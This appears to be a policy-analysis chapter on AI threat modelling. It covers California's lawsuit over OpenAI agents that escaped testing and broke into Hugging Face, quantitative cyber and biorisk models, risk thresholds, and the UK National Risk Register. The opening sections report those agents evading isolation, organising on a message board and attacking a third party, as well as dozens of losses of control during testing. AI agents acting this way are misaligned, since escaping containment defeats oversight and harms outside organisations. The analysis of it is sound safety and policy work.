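On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", mainly on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during its experiments and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

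Bonta argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, since it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents support the claim about foreseeability only if they happened before the attack, but later ones could still support Bonta's argument that OpenAI's testing remains dangerous.

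An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If every major lab has identified the problem, a careful developer should have considered it.

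A better defence would be that OpenAI could foresee the general danger but not this particular event. Its 2025 warning covered models bypassing their isolation, but the company could hardly have predicted that agents would organise themselves on a message board and attack Hugging Face. The more specifically a court describes the event, the less foreseeable it will seem. I think the broader description is fairer here, because the obvious precautions, stronger isolation and closer monitoring, didn't depend on knowing whom the agents would attack. The alert on 27 June also weakens this defence, since by then OpenAI's staff had seen agents moving through the network.

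Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much broader than SB 53. State officials had said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this narrower coverage a mistake. He had proposed a broader bill, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

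Under the EU's Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, with no minimum for deaths or damage. Lawyers could dispute whether this rule covers a research prototype that OpenAI never released. But such a rule gives regulators evidence from small failures before a similar failure causes a disaster.

### Should the law rely on plausibility?

A plausibility test stops a developer's duties from growing without limit. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and testing methods. At that rate, one team would need about four years to work through 50 risks one after another, and a developer could easily imagine more than 50. Overly broad duties would also burden developers whose models pose little danger.

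The foreseeability test is also harder to evade than a minimum probability. If developers had to assess only threats with at least a 1% chance of happening, a company could avoid assessing a threat by hiring an expert who put the chance at 0.1%. Under the foreseeability test, the company has to assess the threat whichever expert's estimate is right.

But a list of plausible threats can go out of date. California wrote its three kinds of dangerous behaviour into the statute, and none of them clearly covers a model that manipulates an election. The state's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of catastrophic risk. The single-incident rule leaves another gap, because a thousand separate cyberattacks that each caused $10 million in damage would cost $10 billion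 in total, yet none would count as a catastrophe. The EU's open-ended search for other risks reduces this problem, but it relies on developers to look for risks that could create more work for them.

Foreseeability is also unclear when a technology is new. Someone has probably published a warning about almost every imaginable AI disaster, so if courts expect developers to know all these warnings, nearly every disaster is foreseeable. If courts instead ask what most developers prepare for, careless developers can excuse themselves by showing that the rest of the industry is careless too.

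The Code isn't binding in California, but it could give courts more definite evidence of which risks experts already considered foreseeable. In July 2025, a year before the break-in, it listed the ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of risk and told developers to isolate their models so that the models could not copy themselves to outside systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may also shape what people around the world expect of developers.

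## Numerical risk models: putting probabilities on AI threats

Neither European nor Californian law requires developers to quantify a threat. Some researchers think developers should do so anyway, and a few have built models to show how. These models draw heavily on nuclear engineering, where regulators once had to choose between planning for one credible disaster and estimating the chances of many.

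### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators judged a reactor design largely by one scenario, the "maximum credible accident", without requiring anyone to estimate how likely it was. For most plants, this was a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Engineers assumed that a plant able to survive that break could survive anything milder.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instead traced many sequences of equipment failure and human error and estimated a probability for each. It found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the huge pipe break did, partly because they happen more often. A small leak can also drain the water while the pressure stays too high for the low-pressure emergency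 pumps to work. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops and those pumps can flood the core.

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, although little radiation got out. Rasmussen's team had studied two plants of other designs and had not predicted this exact sequence. But a valve stuck open drains a reactor much as a small leak does, and the team had warned regulators about that kind of accident.

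The Reactor Safety Study's ranking of the dangers held up better than its probabilities. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before the Three Mile Island accident. The study's central estimate was one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. American commercial plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by 1979, so the estimate implied only about a 2% chance of a meltdown by then. One accident can't prove that the estimate was too low, but it is some evidence.

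Official investigators still recommended more probabilistic analysis after Three Mile Island, and regulators gradually added it to their older design rules. This was reasonable because a regulator could doubt the one-in-20,000 figure and still see that operators needed training for small leaks.

### Six steps from a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, adapt this kind of analysis to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They object that capability thresholds measure only a source of risk. A developer that knows its model has passed a threshold still doesn't know how much harm to expect or how much its safeguards prevent. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds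 of cyberattack and includes one of the nine models in full, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses.

The researchers first chose which scenarios to model. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possible combinations. They favoured combinations that had been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence companies, and looked for attacks where AI would make a noticeable difference. So even this numerical method relies on judgements of plausibility before it estimates any risk. Dropping attacks that AI hardly affects also puts decision usefulness first, since an AI developer can do little about them.

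The second step is to split each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. For an attack, these are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Modellers divide the chance of success further into stages the attacker has to complete, such as getting into the network, gaining an administrator's privileges and encrypting the files. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But if the stages are too small, the model will miss routes that nobody listed, and experts estimating different stages may picture different attacks, so their combined answer might not describe any attack that could really happen.

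The next step is to set a baseline, the risk if criminals got no significant help from AI. In the ransomware scenario, gangs of about ten people exploit a flaw in the public website or devices of a company with 75 to 250 employees, copy its data, encrypt its systems and demand payment.

| Part of the baseline | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
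| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The researchers estimate that an attempt has a 6.4% chance of success. Multiplying the most likely values gives 128 successful attacks a year and a total loss of about $102 million.

Some of these figures rest on long chains of assumptions. To estimate that there were ten gangs, the researchers started with a guess of 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger organisations. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size, that 40% of these gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of that group both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test the review process, Murray and colleagues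 secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the reviews would catch large errors, though only one reviewer was tested.

The fourth step is to connect these figures to what AI models can do. The researchers used two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that earned a reward for the people who found them. Neither covers everything a criminal does. For the extortion stage, where gangs persuade victims to pay, the researchers used Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might at least indicate how well a gang could encrypt files.

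Experts then estimate how each part of the model would change if criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again. For the ransomware model, each expert had to do this for 50 combinations of risk factor and task. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

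Since so few experts were available, the researchers also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. For the other eight attack models, all the estimates of AI's effect come from these simulated experts.

In the last step, a computer draws a value for each part of the model from one expert's range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible expected losses. These are the simulated experts' results for ransomware, from 100,000 draws:

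| What criminals can use | 5th percentile | Most common value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

### How much the ransomware estimate can settle

The top of the late-2025 range is about 200 times the bottom, but even a range this wide can settle some decisions. Suppose a programme of free security checks would halve the losses, saving $4.4 million a year at the bottom of the range and about $870 million at the top. Spending $2 million a year on it looks worthwhile anywhere in the range, and spending $1 billion looks excessive. Whether spending $50 million is worthwhile depends on where in the range the true losses fall.

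The true uncertainty is probably wider than the table suggests. The human experts estimated much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. If the humans are right, $1 billion might not be excessive. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because one AI model simulated them all. The Lewis group likewise criticised the *Reactor Safety Study* for giving too narrow a range.

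Some results for other attacks are odd. In the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies, the best AI of 2025 lowered the expected loss. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would mislead and hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to replace the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more even ones, which lowers the average whether or not AI has any effect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem, advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and recommend the models for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack to defend first.

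The models also leave out several things that a developer or government would need to know. They assume that criminals get full use of an AI's abilities, so they can't show what a developer's safeguards achieve. They don't account for defenders improving in response. They cover nine narrow kinds of attack but don't estimate total cyber risk, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to release a model. The figures for "the best AI" are also out of date, because they assume an AI that can solve 55% of Cybench. Newer models such as OpenAI's Astra are much better at hacking, so the table's second row may now be the better guide.

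Every attacker in the nine models is human. Experts had told Murray and colleagues that AI might lead to entirely new kinds of attack, such as those with an AI agent as the attacker. The researchers admitted that their selection process favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They thought this might be justified because new kinds of attack would probably be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

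The researchers may still have been right about the size of the risk, since the break-in seems to have cost far less than ransomware does. But the break-in led OpenAI to change how it monitors and isolates its models, which ordinary ransomware had not done. An escaping agent was the more useful scenario for a developer deciding how to run its own evaluations, even if it accounted for only a small share of expected losses.

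### Imagining catastrophes, then pricing them

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to find scenarios like this one before they happen. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events considers only the first group. In the proposed process, scenario writers move catastrophes from the third group to the second by imagining them. Insurance underwriters then price each one, decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

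The mathematics comes from insurance. If *N* damaging events happen in a given period and event *i* causes a loss *Zᵢ*, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

In the simplest version, events occur at random at a steady average rate, and the size of each loss is independent of the number of events. The expected total loss is then the average number of events multiplied by the average loss. Suppose an insurer has seen four AI-related incidents a year, costing $50 million each. Based on past events alone, it expects to lose $200 million a year. A speculation team then describes an unprecedented $100 billion catastrophe, which the underwriters judge would happen once in 200 years on average. That adds $500 million a year, so the estimate based on past events had left out most of the insurer's expected loss.

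The process can also make a threat seem less serious. If the underwriters thought the same catastrophe would happen only once in 100,000 years, it would add only $1 million a year. This is one reason to keep the two teams independent, because people who have spent months making a story convincing are badly placed to judge how likely it is.

The proposal's weak point is the underwriters' estimate. An insurer can price house fires using records of thousands of past fires, but for a disaster that has never happened it would have to rely on judgement, as the cybersecurity experts did. In the example, changing the frequency from once in 200 years to once in 2,000 cuts the added loss from $500 million to $50 million, and no record of past losses could show which frequency is right. The proposal is therefore better at widening the list of threats than at ranking the new ones, though it still improves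 on a method that chooses scenarios by how common they have been.

### Forecasting an AI-assisted epidemic

Past data are also scarce for biological attacks, so researchers have relied on forecasts. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that human activity would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

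The experts also considered two safeguards. Developers would keep their most capable models under their own control and make them resistant to jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen their orders and customers. With both in place, the median estimate fell to about 0.4%, close to its initial value.

This is unusually helpful for planning because it estimates the effect of the precautions as well as the danger. Lowering the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4% would prevent at least 1,100 deaths a year on average, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. A government willing to spend $1 million to prevent one death could justify spending $1.1 billion a year on the two safeguards. However, AI developers can't claim all of that benefit, because screening DNA orders would also stop attackers who never use AI.

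Most of the experts expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, before the study came out. An estimate that depends on AI having an ability is useful only if someone keeps checking whether it does. Anyone who accepted all of the experts' estimates, including their dates, would have kept planning around 0.3% when they should have been using a figure closer to 1.5%.

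Passing a written test may matter less than the experts assumed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory and found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of this trial with its results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and the estimates converged noticeably.

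The forecasters also considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and thought such a result would go with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. It seems sensible that the risk would rise less than the success rate, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. A developer can also use the estimate to decide in advance how much a bad result should change its plans, which is hard to work out from a threshold described in words. The original trial used models from mid-2025, so repeating it with current ones would be valuable.

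### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Even with a good risk estimate, someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies first define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, because capabilities are easier to test than risk.

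The epidemic forecasts show how this could work. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. On the median expert's figures, AI with the specified abilities would add 1.2 points without the safeguards, while with them the risk would be 0.1 points above the original baseline. The regulator could therefore set a capability threshold at those abilities and require both safeguards once a model reached it. Developers would then only have to test for the abilities. Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) attempts a similar conversion, from test results to the chance of an attack. For example, it considers what would follow if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points.

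Other industries already use limits like these. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

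Koessler and colleagues think that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a product to sell, that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also worry that companies will produce artificially low estimates to stay under the threshold. For this reason, and because the estimates are so unreliable, they want thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They think regulators can most legitimately set the thresholds, since the public bears the risk.

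OpenAI and Anthropic both use capability thresholds, but neither has published a numerical risk limit from which it derived them. Anthropic now publishes some numerical estimates, such as those for new biological weapons, and the EU's Code of Practice allows for them. So developers are producing more estimates than they were in 2024, but there is still no agreed limit to compare them with.

### Guarantees for the worst events

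For the worst events, some engineers prefer a guarantee to a low probability. Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. A reactor's designers, for instance, may have to show that the plant can survive a specified accident, however unlikely, and also estimate the total risk from everything else. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI.

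This arrangement uses both views of threat models. Planners can choose a few events that must be prevented because they would be so terrible, without agreeing on the odds. They can then use probabilities to divide the rest of the budget among lesser threats, where mistakes are easier to recover from.

Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for an advanced AI model. Engineers design a reactor part by part from known physics, whereas a training process adjusts billions of numbers inside an AI model until it performs well. Developers therefore have no blueprint they can use to prove that the model will never help with a weapon. Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems for this reason.

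Until then, a developer might try to guarantee something about the model's surroundings, such as that it has no internet connection. This is easier to check than an AI's intentions, but people can still apply such a rule badly, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The developer would therefore still need to estimate how often its rule fails.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore some of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction or anything close to it. They can also calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory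 exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing, even when it is expressed as a number.

They add that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting rare events. In the epidemic study, if the true risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 97% chance of ten years without an epidemic. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten such years would therefore do little to show which figure was right. Forecasters also disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

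This is a strong argument against treating a figure for extinction as a measurement. It is weaker against the ransomware model, because criminals attack small companies every day and many victims report their losses. The epidemic forecasts fall in between. Their final probability is hard to check, but researchers have already checked some of the judgements behind it, including when AI would pass the virology test and how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Murray and colleagues hope to do the same for cyberattacks by publishing predictions before trials. They warn that real crime figures will be harder to interpret, because AI and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

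The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to give a number only hides the estimate. A government that turns down the $2 billion precaution in the earlier example acts as though the chance of an attack is below the 4% break-even probability, even if it never says so. If officials had to write the figure down, others could point out errors in it. The experts' mistake about the virology test came to light because they had given dates.

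Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that fit a wide range of risk estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate could justify. But requiring a policy to be worthwhile at negligible risk would rule out even the $20 million security audits, which every expert's estimate justified, unless the audits also prevented something else, such as ordinary theft. A government that applied this requirement to every policy would in effect be using a risk estimate close to zero, which has no better evidence behind it than the other estimates.

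Their better argument, which concerns legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can reasonably be expected to accept, and a contested guess about extinction is a poor reason. This explains why a ban on training large models should need stronger evidence than a programme of audits does. It doesn't show that governments can ignore the estimates altogether, because people exposed to a danger can also demand reasons when the government does nothing about it.

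Governments can often use these figures even if they don't trust them much. The tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of eight, but either would justify a precaution that breaks even at a probability of 0.05%, even if both groups had overestimated the risk sevenfold. Only the higher median would justify a precaution that breaks even at 1%, so a government that relied on either median for that decision would mostly be choosing which group to believe.

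## The UK National Risk Register: planning for the reasonable worst case

Governments have been choosing scenarios to prepare for floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks for longer than AI developers have been choosing theirs. For each risk, British officials write one severe but plausible scenario, plan around it, and then estimate its likelihood and score its harm.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of an internal assessment. Its main readers are emergency planners, businesses and charities. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) calls the register a planning tool and warns readers not to treat it as a prediction. The warning is fair, but planners still compare the risks partly by likelihood.

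### How officials assess a risk

Officials start by asking experts in government, universities and industry what could go wrong. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each risk then has an owner, usually a government department, which must estimate its likelihood and impact. The government updates the list as circumstances change. In 2026 it added cyberattacks on water and police systems, and removed disruption to gas supplies from Russia because Britain now depends less on Russian gas.

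The owner next writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. A hospital manager can use those details to work out how much fuel the backup generators need, but could not do so from a warning that "flooding may occur". Panels from industry, charities, universities and local organisations then challenge the assessment, partly to prevent groupthink.

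Likelihood comes next. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out five bands. For accidents and natural hazards, they give the chance of the scenario in the next five years. For malicious threats, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, the period is only two years because these threats can change much faster. The two periods make the bands harder to compare than they look, as we can see by converting them to a yearly chance:

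| Score | Chance in the whole period | Yearly chance, accident or hazard | Yearly chance, malicious threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

A flood and a cyberattack with the same likelihood score can therefore differ in yearly likelihood by a factor of about two and a half, even if both are at the same point in the band.

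Finally, officials score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the overall score, so a disaster that causes catastrophic harm of one kind can score 5 even if it causes little harm of the other kinds. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for the loss of drinking water to 5 after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than it had expected.

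The two scores place each risk in a square on a chart, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Planners can see which risks are both likely and severe, but the chart doesn't show how much anyone could do about them. A pandemic and the loss of drinking water share a square, but a stock of vaccines would help only with the pandemic.

### The pandemic entry

The pandemic scenario in the 2026 edition involves an unknown disease that makes up to half the population ill. The government puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years and its impact at 5. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care, that 2.5% would die and that the emergency would last at least nine months. If we apply those rates to half of a population of 69 million, about 1.4 million people would need hospital care and about 860,000 would die.

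These figures are for an "unmitigated" pandemic, in which nobody does much to stop the disease, so they correspond to L in the break-even formula, the loss without the precaution. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK despite lockdowns and vaccines, so the assumed death toll isn't absurdly high.

A likelihood band as wide as 5–25% is precise enough for many decisions. The government says it is backing its new pandemic strategy with about £1 billion of health protection measures. Suppose we value preventing a death at £2 million. At a likelihood of 5%, the measures would justify their cost if they could prevent 10,000 of the 860,000 deaths, or about 1.2%. At 25%, they would need to prevent only 2,000. A better pandemic forecast would not show whether the measures can do this, because that depends on medicine and logistics.

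### Likelihood comes in twice

Officials judge likelihood when they write the scenario and again when they score it. The first judgement is rough. They leave out "highly unlikely extremes", but the guide sets no probability threshold for what counts as extreme.

Officials also seem to apply the rule flexibly. The register includes a complete failure of the national electricity network, which the guide describes as "highly unlikely". The lowest likelihood band has no minimum, so a scenario with a 0.01% chance could be listed. A sensible explanation is that officials ask whether a scenario is too far-fetched to plan for, and they include a national power cut because everyone understands how it could happen and what they would need to do. Their first judgement would then be partly about usefulness, even though the definition mentions only plausibility.

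The second use of probability is the likelihood score on the chart, which depends on which version of the risk officials chose to describe. Suppose a two-week flood has a 4% chance of happening in five years and a four-week flood has a 0.8% chance. The danger to the public is the same whichever flood the department describes, but likelihood scores 3 if it picks the shorter one and drops to 2 if it picks the longer one, while the impact score might also rise.

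People can also mistake this number for the chance of the whole risk. Some invented figures for pandemics in the next five years show how far apart the two can be, assuming that at most one of these happens:

| Version | Chance | Deaths | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder than the reasonable worst case | 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Reasonable worst case | 10% | 860,000 | 86,000 |
| Extreme | 0.5% | 5 million | 25,000 |

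The chance of any pandemic is 30.5%, but the register's likelihood score reflects only the version with a 10% chance. A care home estimating how often it will need extra staff should use the 30.5% figure. The register also leaves out the extreme version, which accounts for more than a fifth of the expected deaths. It gives only one point on Kaplan and Garrick's full curve, which would show all three versions.

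Leaving out the extreme version is reasonable if the same precautions would help in all three cases. A hospital that could cope with the reasonable worst case would be better prepared for something worse. The omission is more harmful if the extreme version needs a different plan, perhaps for keeping food and electricity supplies going when most workers are ill or afraid to leave home. Planners can't tell whether it needs a different plan without looking at it at least briefly.

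The government reduces this problem by preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as disrupted services and large numbers of casualties. It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency, so an error in any one likelihood score matters less. The earlier case for taking one precaution against a hundred unlikely AI failures, rather than a separate precaution for each, rests on the same reasoning.

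### What Covid-19 revealed

Before 2020, the government's pandemic planning concentrated on influenza. An internal assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that influenza had its own entry and reasonable worst case. The 2017 public register included an influenza pandemic that could kill up to 750,000 people. Its separate entry for other emerging diseases gave an expected death toll of no more than about 100.

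Covid-19 matched neither entry, because it was a coronavirus that killed people on the scale officials had expected only from influenza. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that officials had relied too heavily on one scenario and its likelihood. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt mainly with the effects of a disease that was already spreading and too little with stopping the spread.

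To fix this, officials needed a scenario that raised different questions, not one with a higher death toll, since the 750,000 deaths in the scenario were already far more than Covid-19 caused. Planning for a severe coronavirus would have forced them to ask how to test and trace large numbers of people, whether to close the borders, and what a lockdown would do to schools and businesses. These questions seemed less urgent for influenza because officials did not expect to be able to contain it.

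Choosing influenza was understandable. It had caused four pandemics in about a hundred years, so a planner who ranked diseases by likelihood would probably have put it first. But SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012 were recent warnings about coronaviruses, and ranking influenza first was no reason to plan only for influenza.

Suppose a severe influenza pandemic had a 10% chance of happening, a severe coronavirus pandemic had a 4% chance, and either would kill 400,000 people. For £500 million, the government could buy antiviral drugs that prevent a fifth of the deaths from influenza but none from a coronavirus. For another £500 million, it could prepare a testing system that prevents two-fifths of the deaths from a coronavirus but does little against influenza. On average, the drugs would save 8,000 lives at £62,500 each, and the testing system would save 6,400 at about £78,000 each. Both would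 be excellent value, but a government that planned only for influenza would buy the drugs and probably never consider the testing system.

Hallett recommended that the UK stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. She also recommended that planners consider how to prevent an emergency, how several risks might combine, how each would affect vulnerable people, and what the country could actually do in response.

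The Royal Academy of Engineering had already made some of the same criticisms in a review of the government's method, summarised in its *Building resilience*. The Academy recommended using several scenarios to explore each risk and paying more attention to the connections between risks. It also recommended giving likelihood less weight relative to a risk's impact and the country's preparedness for it. That would bring the method closer to the decision-first view, because preparedness, unlike likelihood, shows where a plan is weak.

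### What the government changed

The government replaced the influenza scenario with a general one. By 2023 the pandemic entry covered known and unknown diseases, with an "unassumed transmission route", so planners could no longer assume that the disease would spread as influenza does. But the scenario was still a respiratory pandemic, which leaves out diseases that spread mainly by other routes, such as contaminated water.

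The numbers hardly changed from the 2011 influenza strategy, which also assumed that up to half of the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die. Planners are now less likely to assume the wrong disease, but they still have one set of figures to plan around. A disease that infected a tenth as many people and killed ten times the share of them would cause just as many deaths but call for a very different response. For instance, tracing patients' contacts would be far easier with fewer patients.

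The register does include several versions of some other risks. It has separate entries for tidal, river and surface water flooding, and its matrix has two entries for power cuts. In a progress report on its resilience plan, the government says it now updates its assessments continually (UK government, 2026). Frequent updates help with risks that change quickly, but they don't replace a second scenario.

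The single scenario is still the normal format, even among health specialists. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* considers health risks in more detail than the national register but also gives each one a reasonable worst-case scenario. This keeps the number of scenarios manageable. If officials wrote three versions of each of the 87 standalone risks, they would have 261 scenarios to assess and update, and a local council would struggle to plan for them all. Extra versions are most useful where they would lead to different precautions, as separate scenarios for influenza and a coronavirus would have.

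The national risk assessment that the Netherlands published in 2022 is partly comparable to the UK register. A network of research institutes and other organisations grouped threats into themes and wrote about 60 scenarios across them. The analysts wanted scenarios serious enough to disrupt the country, and they could include more than one version of a threat. Like British officials, they scored both likelihood and impact, using five bands for likelihood.

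Malicious threats rarely have a long enough record for analysts to estimate their likelihood by counting past cases. The established Dutch method lets analysts choose a likelihood band by asking how conceivable an attack is and whether there are concrete signs that someone is preparing one. This is less misleading than a percentage with no data behind it, and readers can see what evidence would move a threat to a higher band. However, "conceivable" is close to "plausible", so a vivid story could lead analysts to rate an attack as more likely, which is the mistake the forecasters in Istanbul made.

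### AI in the 2026 register

The government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire. A chronic risk does its damage gradually over many years. The government counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses these risks separately in its Chronic Risks Analysis. The owners of acute risks must explain how chronic ones could make them worse. According to the guide, AI can make cyberattacks faster and allow less skilled people to carry them out.

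This system deals reasonably well with AI as a tool for human attackers. A department that already plans for cyberattacks can raise its estimate when AI makes them easier. An unintended disaster caused by an AI system is harder to place. AI loss of control is not among the new risks the government named in July or in the guide's list of the country's most significant risks.

In February 2026, someone in Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios, estimate their likelihood, explain why they were missing from the national register, or promise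 to add them.

The science department received a related question on the same day about how the government coordinated its preparations for losing control of AI. Narayan's (2026) answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, described both research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research. These may make a loss of control less likely, but the answer did not identify who would coordinate the response if it happened.

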